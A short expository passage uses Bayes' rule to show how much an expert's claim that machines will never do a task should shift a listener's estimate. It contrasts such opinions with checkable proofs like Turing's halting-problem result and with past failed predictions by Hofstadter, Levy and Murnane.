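Bayes' rule shows how much an expert's opinion should count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that machines will never be able to do a certain task, and an expert then says that they never will. If experts say this about 80 percent of the tasks that are impossible for machines and 10 percent of those that are possible, the listener's estimate should rise to about 47 percent. If experts instead say it about 60 percent of the possible tasks, the estimate should rise only to about 13 percent. An expert with a poor record therefore gives the listener little reason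 to move from the original 10 percent. The estimate should fall below that only if experts are more likely to say "never" about possible tasks than about impossible ones.

This calculation applies to an expert's opinion, not to an argument that anyone can check. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer would fool an average judge at least 30 percent of the time in a five-minute conversation. No program clearly did this by then, but that failure doesn't weaken his proof about the halting problem.

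The record of past predictions matters more when an argument contains a premise that nobody can check. Hofstadter, Levy and Murnane each had good reason to think that one approach would fail, but they wrongly assumed that no other approach would work. That assumption has failed so often that any new argument relying on it deserves less confidence. These past errors are no reason to doubt a theorem about every possible machine, because such a theorem does not rely on that assumption.
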